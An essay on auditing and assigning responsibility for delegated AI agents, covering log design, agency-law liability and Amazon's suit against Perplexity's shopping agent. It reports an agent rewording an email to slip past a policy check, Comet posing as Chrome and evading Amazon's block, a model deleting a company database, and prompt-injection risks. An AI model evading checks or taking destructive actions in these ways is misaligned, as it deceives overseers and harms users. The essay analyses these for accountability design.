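Whoever takes over from a stopped AI agent must find out what it did and who authorized it. Agency law addresses this problem by requiring a legal agent to keep the principal's property separate from everyone else's, record what is received and paid out on the principal's behalf, and account to the principal for it. Legislatures have written the record-keeping duty into power-of-attorney statutes. Florida's requires records of "all receipts, disbursements, and transactions", and Maine's uses almost the same words.

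Keeping money and information separate makes the records usable. If a human assistant paid the household's electricity bill from an account that also held his own money, it would be hard to tell whose spending had caused a later overdraft fee. A bills account that only the AI agent draws on avoids this problem. A company that runs one AI agent for many households must also keep their information separate. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, warn that an AI agent with shared storage can apply material from one user's task to another's even without an attack.

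The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Duties of Agents and Principals* describes a legal agent's duty to account for all the money and property that the principal gave them. An AI agent mostly receives permissions and information, so its records should account for those too. The householder should be able to see what the agent read and did, which permissions it had at the time, and who granted them and why.

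### What an ordinary log leaves out

Computer logs typically record who did what to which resource, and when. In Bucci and colleagues' file-sharing example, Alice gives Carol access to a file because Bob wants Carol's help. The log might look like this:

```
Mon 09:10  Alice lets Bob read budget.xls
Tue 14:30  Alice lets Carol read budget.xls
Thu 11:05  Carol reads budget.xls
```

On Friday, Alice learns that Carol has passed the budget to a competitor. Every line of the log is true, but it makes Alice look like the person who brought Carol in. A better entry for Tuesday would be:

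```
Tue 14:30  Alice lets Carol read budget.xls
           requested by:  Bob
           purpose:       check the figures for Friday's bid
           responsible:   Bob, for Carol's use of the file
```

Alice can now raise the matter with Bob, who chose Carol. The stated purpose also shows that passing on the budget was a misuse. If Bob later asks Alice to remove Carol's access, the entry shows why he has a say. Bucci and colleagues point out that with the first log, Alice would have to rely on her memory alone.

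Investigators can't reliably fill these gaps afterwards. Suppose the householder has asked the AI agent to pay the bills, her partner has asked it to compare health insurance, and it does both on the same evening. The log shows that it opened a hospital bill, which could belong to either task. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that this ambiguity arises in any log whose entries don't identify the grant they fall under. The same log fits different ways of dividing its entries between two grants, so investigators can't tell from the log which division is right.

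Mishra and Sharad also simulated a workplace with 10,000 users and 100,000 AI agents. In two of the three kinds of workflow, grouping actions by trace, an identifier that links the steps of one computation, found a median of only 6% and 4% of the actions taken under a grant. Combining traces with timing, user and tool found all of them, but typically more than a thousand groupings fitted the log equally well. If a gateway writes the grant's identifier into each record as the action happens, only one grouping is possible. In a small trial, this added 247 bytes to each record and less than a third of a millisecond to nearly every call. The gateway can't record actions that bypass it.

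### A record of one payment

In the household's delegation chain, the bill checker corrects the meter reading and a payment agent at another company pays the bill. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that every program in such a chain can have a valid identity while the link back to the task a human authorized disappears. A record that preserves the link might contain these entries:

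| Question | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | payment of $118 to the electricity company, Thursday, March 12, 10:02 | bank |
| Which program made the request? | payment agent, run 5c1 | payment firm |
| Under which grant? | grant 3: electricity company only, up to $120, before Friday | bill checker's company |
| Where did that grant come from? | grant 2, from the household's AI agent, under grant 1, from the householder | each grantor's system |
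| At whose request? | bill checker, 09:58 | payment firm |
| For what purpose? | February bill, after a corrected meter reading | bill checker's company |
| On what evidence? | fingerprint of the corrected invoice | electricity company |
| Did a person approve? | householder approved grant 1 on March 2; this payment needed no separate approval | bank |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the invoice, so altering the invoice changes the code. The companies should also record refusals. Nian and colleagues describe an AI agent that gets approval for a reworded email after a policy check blocks its first version. Without a record of the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy.

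The bank writes the approval entry because an AI agent's own note that "the householder agreed" is weak evidence. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe an invented case in which a firm's policy requires a person to approve a grant before its AI agent emails a document outside the firm. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation in its chat window, but the server that issues grants has no record of a matching grant. If the server's records are complete, the email broke the policy. If some records are missing, Zhao and colleagues treat the question as undecidable, because a matching grant may have been among them.

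### Can investigators rely on the record?

*Hearsay* (2026) tested records from five harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and connect its model to tools. Language models and a panel of people read the records of fourteen tasks and answered questions about what had happened. They could name what went wrong in up to nine out of ten runs. But the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to a record, and the two best at naming faults couldn't tell what a harness had left out. In all sixteen agent frameworks the researchers audited, only the harness wrote the record.

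Digital signatures don't solve this, because a program can sign an incomplete record. In a test from the same research, reported by Zhao and colleagues, the harness's log had a hash chain, where each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before. Checking the chain caught none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28. The bank already keeps a separate record of the household's payments. There may be no independent record of which files the AI agent reads, so the mail provider or operating system would have to keep one. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses, but Zhao and colleagues note that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

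In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems from the Forensic Analysis of OpenClaw*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular assistant that people run on their own computers, by comparing copies of the disk saved after each action. The assistant's transcripts were detailed enough to trace many actions back to a request. However, OpenClaw deleted its running logs after 24 hours and didn't store the full text the model had been given when it made a decision. The same request also didn't always leave the same traces, since a request for a reminder could create a scheduled job or change a text file. Investigators could also blame the user for an instruction that the AI agent gave to a helper, because the helper's transcript shows it as a message from the user.

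### The privacy cost of a full record

A record detailed enough to settle every dispute would contain much of the household's private life. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including rejected plans. OpenClaw's transcripts already contain the full text of users' messages.

Mishra and Sharad's records leave out prompts and file contents, and keep only facts such as the grant, the action and the resource. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields needed to check a claim, with limits on who can see them and for how long. In the sample record, the householder could keep the invoice and give the companies its fingerprint. In a dispute, she could produce the invoice for anyone to check against the fingerprint. This works poorly for short facts, because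 someone could find a bank balance by computing the fingerprint of every plausible amount. Bare facts, such as a payment to a cancer clinic, can also be revealing.

A brief record also makes some investigations harder. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a hidden instruction that passes through several steps before it causes harm, so investigators have to trace which document influenced each action. For that they need the document, or at least someone who still has it. A reasonable compromise is to keep brief records of grants and payments for years, and to store full transcripts under the householder's control until the deadline for disputing a payment has passed.

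### Assigning a right and delegating a duty

A complete record shows who did what, but not who should answer for it. Szabo draws on contract law, which treats rights and duties differently when someone passes them on. If Alice is owed $100 and assigns that right to Bob, Bob can collect the money and Alice no longer can. If she has promised to paint a house and delegates the job to Bob, she must still see that the house gets painted. She acts as a surety, someone who is responsible if another person fails to perform.

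People in computer security call both operations "delegating authority", which obscures the difference. In Szabo's example, permission to use a mail server combines a right to send email with a duty not to send spam. He suggests that earlier holders of such a permission act as guarantors for later ones. If a permission can't cause significant harm, such as permission to use a megabyte of disk space, he sees no need to track who holds it.

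Agency law already has a version of this rule. According to the American Law Institute, a legal agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Suppose the payment firm in the household's chain sends the $118 to the wrong account. The bill checker's company would compensate the household and then recover the money from the payment firm. The householder wouldn't need to know the payment firm existed, and the bill checker's company would have a reason to choose its helpers carefully.

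The rule works less well at the top of the chain. As the first holder, the householder would be surety to the bank for everyone below her. If the payment agent flooded the bank with requests, she could owe damages because of a company she had never heard of. It seems fairer to limit her liability to the amount of her grant, and to make the companies answer for the rest. A surety also needs enough money to pay, which a small firm serving a million households may not have.

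Szabo's exception for harmless permissions is narrow. A prepaid card that only the electricity company can charge comes close to his example of disk space. Reading a tax return uses nothing up, but permission to read one isn't harmless, because the reader can later use the contents to do harm.

### Blame without a central register

If Bob stands surety for Carol, Alice still needs a way to tell their requests apart. Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, designed a protocol called Horton to do this for capabilities. Critics had objected that a capability works for anyone who holds it, so the records can't show whom to blame. In the file-sharing example, Horton would work as follows:

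1. Bob already has his own connection to Alice's file, and Alice's system logs every request on it against Bob. He asks the system to create a connection for Carol.
2. Alice's system creates one, labels it "Carol", and seals it so that only Carol can open it.
3. Bob passes the sealed connection to Carol.
4. Carol's system opens it and confirms that it came from Alice.
5. Alice's system logs Carol's requests against Carol. Alice can cut Carol off without affecting Bob.

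The seal stops Bob from using Carol's connection and leaving her with the blame. The check in step 4 stops him from giving her a fake file and letting her blame Alice for it.

Horton doesn't need a global registry of identities. "Carol" is whoever can open what others seal for Carol, much as a secret key identifies its holder. "Carol" could therefore be Bob under another name, so Miller and colleagues have Alice keep blaming Bob until she has reason to believe that Carol is independent of him. This would be a sensible limit on Szabo's rule, since Bob would be responsible for Carol's actions only until she could be held responsible herself.

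Horton identifies a responsible party but doesn't record the purpose of a request. It also depends on that party caring about being cut off, but an attacker whose AI agent loses access can start another one under a new name.

### Who answers for the AI agent?

Bucci and colleagues emphasize that an AI agent can't be the responsible party, because nobody can punish it and it may have existed for only a few seconds. They compare its identifier to the serial number of a car that has run into yours, which matters much less than who was driving. They conclude that responsibility tracking has almost no benefit for such agents. That seems too pessimistic, because the company behind a short-lived program usually still exists a month later. The record should name that company in a field that the AI agent can't change.

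Bucci and colleagues list the user who wrote the prompt, the provider of the AI agent, its developer and the model's provider as possible responsible parties. The case for holding the user responsible rests on the principle, which Dalley finds in agency law, that people who act through others shouldn't escape the consequences. The householder chose the AI agent, set the grant and benefits from the work. If she handed over her bank login when the bank offered a capped token, it is fair for her to bear part of the loss. But Bucci and colleagues think it unfair to blame someone whose prompt was harmless. A householder who wrote "Prevent late fees" couldn't tell from those words that the AI agent might put the savings into a cryptocurrency it had invented, and she can't repair the software afterwards.

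The company that deploys the AI agent can repair at least some of it. It chooses the tools, default limits and records, and can spread losses across its customers. The closest legal model is an employer's liability for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. The American Law Institute's rule excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Applied literally to software, that exception might excuse the company whenever an attacker had taken control of its AI agent. This would be a poor result, because the company can defend against such attacks much better than its customers can.

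Developers write the code that connects the model to its tools, so they should be responsible for a missing check. The developer and the deployer are often the same company. OpenClaw, however, is free software that users install on their own computers, so the users are in effect the deployers. Its developers could hardly insure every user.

The model's provider can correct a flaw that affects thousands of products at once, which is a strong reason to give it some of the liability. But it usually doesn't know what a particular grant allows, and it can't add a spending cap that the bank has left out.

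Several of these parties can contribute to one loss. When PocketOS lost its database, Anthropic's model deleted a volume, Cursor's software allowed it, PocketOS had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway had stored the backups with the live data. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, calls this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to an organization's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result.

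The householder shouldn't have to solve that problem before she gets her money back. She could claim first from the company that deployed her AI agent, and the company would then use the records to recover what it could from the others. If a payment exceeded the grant, the bank should have refused it. If the grant was too broad because of a default setting, the company that chose the default should pay. But if the householder widened the grant despite a clear warning, she should bear some of the loss.

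Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the relevant information. Courts often resolve such doubts against a trustee or legal agent who failed to keep proper accounts. A similar rule for companies that run AI agents would give those companies a good reason to keep the records.

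## Whether a user may delegate against a platform's wishes

The household's bank has so far checked tokens, enforced caps and kept records, but some companies don't want to deal with AI agents at all. Suppose the householder could buy light bulbs through her Amazon account herself but would rather have an AI agent log in and buy them, and Amazon objects. If a person may do something in her account, may she have an AI agent do it for her against the platform's wishes?

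### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for its user. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a lawyer's letter to the AI company dated October 31, gives Amazon's account of how the dispute began. In November 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature was buying goods for customers through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep AI agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms. In August 2025, Amazon found the Assistant shopping in customers' own accounts while Comet identified itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked the Assistant, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

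Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. It alleged that Perplexity's trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity had already called Amazon's demands bullying. On March 9, 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the court thought access against Amazon's wishes could be illegal even with the user's permission.

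The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused that order about a week later and vacated it on August 4. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10. The case then went back to the district court.

### Who "accesses" the account

Under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded its authorization, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The district court focused on authorization, but the Ninth Circuit asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all.

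Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the Assistant handles a request:

1. The user asks it to find an item on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on her computer sends the resulting requests to Amazon.

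Perplexity's servers therefore never contact Amazon's. The judges relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case, to interpret "access" as entering a computer system. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does so. The judges read "whoever" as a person and considered the Assistant a tool, so they concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. California's statute defines access more broadly, but its application still depends on which person gained access or caused it.

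The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favor. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), they worried that Amazon's reading could make users criminally liable just for using an AI-assisted browser.

Calling the Assistant a tool does not settle who is using it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the definition of "whoever" that the court cited, which includes companies, so Perplexity could be the one using the tool. The court decided that the user was, mainly because the requests came from her computer.

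That fact also helped the court distinguish *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, its own 2016 decision. Power ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and it used Facebook members' accounts with their permission. After Facebook objected, the court held that Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the members. That rule would seem to favor Amazon, but the 2026 judges observed that the earlier court had simply assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused mostly on authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without passing through a member's computer.

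*Power Ventures* is still law, so an AI agent that runs on its provider's servers might need permission from both the user and the platform. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could control the Assistant enough to be entering Amazon's servers itself. That question could matter a great deal, because some AI agents already run on their providers' computers. Two products could buy the same light bulbs from the same account on the householder's instructions, but only the one running on its provider's servers might raise a hacking claim, and she would probably not know which one that was.

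### Whose errand it is

Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* proposes a test based on agency law that would not depend on where the software runs. A provider whose AI agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to share her authorization to use the account. The platform could rebut this presumption by showing that the provider had used the session for its own purposes. In the household's case, the provider could look up light bulbs for the householder, but could not use her login to collect Amazon's prices for use in its own product.

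Wu argues that a person who may enter an account doesn't lose that authorization by using a tool the platform forbids. In *Van Buren*, a police sergeant took money to search a license plate database that he was entitled to use. His department's policy forbade such a search, but the Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Wu compares Amazon's objection to the Assistant with that policy, since both restrict how someone uses a system she may enter. He applies the same reasoning to Comet's disguise, because Amazon aimed its block at the customer's software and her login remained valid.

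The test suits agency law's concern with purpose better than a rule about where a server is would. It is harder to apply, because Amazon can't see what the householder asked for. Wu replies that Amazon can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest in a lawsuit. But a provider often has more than one purpose. Kaba objects that Perplexity's terms give the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories. If a provider keeps a purchase history to complete the order and later uses it to improve its own products, a court would have to decide when the householder's errand ended. Wu finds no sign in the record that Perplexity has done this.

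Even if courts adopted this test, it would only decide who has committed computer trespass. Amazon could still have other claims.

### What the ruling leaves to contract

The judges decided only whether Amazon would probably win its hacking claims on the evidence so far, and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They did not address tort claims, and in a footnote they preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service.

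A website that loses a claim under hacking law can still win one for breach of contract. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that this was not access without authorization under the CFAA. Ropes & Gray notes that a district court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended when both sides agreed to a judgment that gave LinkedIn $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

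The householder has accepted Amazon's terms too. Wu observes that the terms let Amazon close the accounts of customers who direct AI agents in violation of them, though nothing in the record suggests that it has done this to anyone using the Assistant. In Hohfeld's scheme, the August ruling means that Perplexity probably didn't breach one duty. It gives the householder no claim against Amazon if Amazon keeps her AI agent out, and she may owe Amazon a duty not to use one. In comments on McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks where the ruling leaves users if they are the ones who access the site. He worries that websites will use contracts to restrict ordinary activities, but also sees why the law might respect Amazon's clearly stated wishes.

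Amazon has since relied more on contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could reopen the question of access.

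Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Muse's users saw a popup stating that access by an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said earlier that it keeps such details in secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. This arrangement resembles the custodian described above. It would protect the password from a leak through the model, but would not stop Muse from misusing the account.

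An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 feature, which bought through its own accounts. It fits less well when a customer has software use her existing account to place an order she could place herself.

### A right to choose the means

Zhang and Xu would give users a limited right in this situation. Zhang and Xu call it a delegation right, meaning an account holder's right to authorize an automated proxy to use the privileges she already has. The right has four features:

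- It is revocable, so the user can end the proxy's access.
- It preserves identity. The user remains the account holder, and the proxy acts as her representative.
- It is limited in scope. The proxy may do only what the user may do and has authorized.
- It is specific to the mode of use. It concerns how she exercises an existing right and gives her no new ones.

Several familiar rights come close to this one without including it:

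| Right | What it covers | What it leaves open for the light bulbs |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | the platform's servers, software and databases | whether the owner must accept orders that a customer's AI agent places |
| Ordinary use | whether the householder may shop there | whether she has to click the buttons herself |
| Account transfer | replacing the account holder with someone else | whether she can remain the customer and send a proxy |
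| Data portability | taking her data, such as her order history, to another service | whether an AI agent may act inside the account |
| Programmatic access (an API) | the requests that a platform offers to outside developers | whether she may use an AI agent if the platform offers no suitable interface |

Zhang and Xu would not protect proxies that get around security systems, ignore a revocation or exceed the user's own privileges. This rules out an AI agent that defeats a test meant to keep out bots, even though the user could pass the test herself. It is less clear whether Perplexity's way around Amazon's block would count as getting around a security system. Amazon called the block a security measure, but Wu sees it as a rule about which software customers may use.

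### Investment before bargaining

Zhang and Xu compare three answers to the question of who should have residual control over whether a user may delegate to an AI agent. In their model, a user, an agent's provider and a platform all invest before they bargain. The user invests in her workflows, the provider in adapting its agent to the platform, and the platform in defenses against fraud. No contract can fully specify these investments, and the parties can't recover the cost if the bargaining goes badly.

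The parties then divide the gains according to the Shapley value, which considers every order in which the three could join and gives each party the average of what it adds. Let v(all) be the gain when all three cooperate, and v(UA) the gain that the user and the provider can obtain without the platform's agreement. If no other pair and no single party can produce a gain, the shares are:

```
platform:           [v(all) − v(UA)] / 3
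user:               v(all) / 3 + v(UA) / 6
agent's provider:   v(all) / 3 + v(UA) / 6
```

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a shopping agent is worth $120 a year more than shopping by hand. Under platform control, the platform can block the agent, so v(UA) is zero and the user, the provider and the platform get $40 each. Under user control, the user and the provider can obtain $90 without the platform's help, so the platform's share falls to $10 and the other two get $55 each.

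Suppose the provider can spend $25 adapting the agent to this shop, which would add $60 to the gain wherever the agent is allowed to work. Under platform control, the provider would get a third of the improvement, or $20, so it wouldn't spend the money. Under user control, it would get half, or $30, and would go ahead. Economists call the first outcome a hold-up problem, and the supplier who rebuilt her workshop around a customer's machine faced the same one.

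User control creates a different problem. Suppose a $10 safeguard would prevent $24 of harm to other customers. The provider would pay for the safeguard but wouldn't bear the harm, so it would leave the safeguard out.

The third answer is certified delegation, in which an AI agent gets protected access only if it meets requirements that somebody can verify. Zhang and Xu list explicit authorization, revocability, auditability, limits on the rate of requests, minimal use of data and measures to reduce risk. The platform may not refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated, but it may still refuse an uncertified one. If the certificate requires the safeguard, and a platform would also insist on it in any deal of its own, the example works out like this:

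| Yearly amount per user | Platform control | User control | Certified delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the AI agent | $120 | $180 | $180 |
| Cost of adapting it | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Cost of the safeguard | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Harm to others | $0 | $24 | $0 |
| Net gain for everyone | $110 | $131 | $145 |
| Provider's share after its costs | $30 | $60 | $50 |

The provider would prefer user control, but it will seek the certificate because $50 is better than the $30 it would get by bargaining without one. Zhang and Xu's own simulations support the same conclusion, with smaller losses under certified delegation than under either alternative. They describe their parameters as illustrative, not as estimates for any real dispute. The simulations therefore show that the argument is coherent, but not that certification would work at Amazon.

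Other figures can change the ranking. If the harm to others were $80 instead of $24, user control would produce a net gain of only $75, well below the gain under platform control. If getting the certificate cost another $25 per user, the provider would keep $25 and would do better by bargaining with the platform. Certification also leaves the platform with $10 instead of $40, which could weaken its incentive to invest in the fraud prevention every customer needs. Zhang and Xu accept that no one regime is best everywhere, and they favor user control where the AI agent creates most of the value and platform control where the main concern is security or harm to outsiders.

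### What a certificate would change

The dispute over Comet's disguise shows why a certificate has to bind both the agent and the platform. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) describes Perplexity's refusal to send a user-agent string, a short label that would have told Amazon when a customer had activated the AI agent. Amazon wanted the label partly so that it could block the agent, so an agent that sent it would have lost the access that a disguised agent kept. Under certified delegation, the agent would have to identify itself, but Amazon could no longer refuse it solely for being an AI agent.

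Amazon has some good reasons to want that label. Kaba cites security researchers who found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection and phishing. If a hijacked AI agent sends orders to a stranger's address, Amazon must deal with the complaints, and a disguised agent is harder to find among millions of human customers. Automated shopping can also increase the load on a site and make fraud harder to detect. The Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity harm limited, but limited evidence in one case doesn't show that the risk is unimportant.

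Kaba's complaint about the shopping experience is less persuasive. The Assistant may miss the best price or fail to add an item to a delivery already on its way, but a customer who chose the Assistant can judge this for herself and stop using it. The judges also thought users would hold the Assistant responsible. Amazon also has a commercial interest in blocking AI agents, because they can bypass its advertising and recommendations. Zhang and Xu warn that the same technical restriction can both protect security and keep out a competitor.

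Delegation can give the householder access to her account as well as save her time. Wu groups AI agents with password managers and accessibility tools, which also act for an account holder inside her account. If the householder's eyesight were too poor to use the website, a rule that she must click every button herself would in practice keep her out of her own account.

Much would depend on who issues the certificates. A platform that wrote its own test could make it impossible to pass, while one that had to accept any certificate might get some from careless certifiers. An independent certifier would be better. The platform could still suspend a certified agent at once if it had evidence of a specific danger, but should then have to show that evidence to an outside party. Shops and banks would also need different tests, since a mistaken purchase is much easier to reverse than a transfer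 to a thief.

### Messages from people who never agreed

Zhang and Xu contrast shopping with closed social networks, where an AI agent might summarize conversations, organize contacts or draft replies. Their example is a dispute between WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, and Doubao, an AI assistant from ByteDance. Suppose the householder's sister describes a medical diagnosis in a family chat. The householder, who is allowed to read the message, asks her AI agent to summarize the week's chats. The company that runs the agent then receives a copy of the message without the sister's consent.

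Giving an AI agent access to the householder's messages may expose the sister more than showing her message to a friend would, even if she accepted the risk of it being shown when she sent it. People usually think about a message before they show it to someone, but an agent may read years of conversations at once, including those with people the householder barely remembers. If many users give agents this access, the company could learn a good deal about someone who has never used its product. If the agent also writes the householder's replies, the sister may confide more because she believes the householder is answering.

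The delegation right as defined gives the sister little protection. Zhang and Xu exclude from it any AI agent that exposes other people's data outside the authorized task, but the householder authorizes the task and could authorize a summary of everything. They do say that privacy and authenticity should carry more weight in a social network than in a shop, which would favor the platform or a stricter certificate.

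But a platform's veto isn't a reliable substitute for the sister's consent. WeChat may have its own reasons to keep out another company's assistant, and they would apply equally to chats that contain nothing private. If a platform let its own AI read the same messages, it would not be protecting her by excluding other companies' AIs. Amazon is in a similar position as a retailer. Wu points out that its "Buy for Me" feature makes purchases on other companies' sites.

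A certificate for messaging could treat reading and sending separately. An AI agent might read only the chats that the householder selects, process them on her device and delete its copies when the summary is finished. It could draft replies for her to send, and label any that it sends by itself. The certifier would need records to check this, but these records should show only which chat the agent opened and when.

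These limits still leave the choice with the householder. WeChat could give the sister a say by adding a setting that keeps her messages away from other people's AI agents, which it could enforce because it delivers the messages to both of them. The householder could still photograph the messages, but the setting would let WeChat cite the sister's wishes, as well as its own, as a reason to refuse an AI agent.
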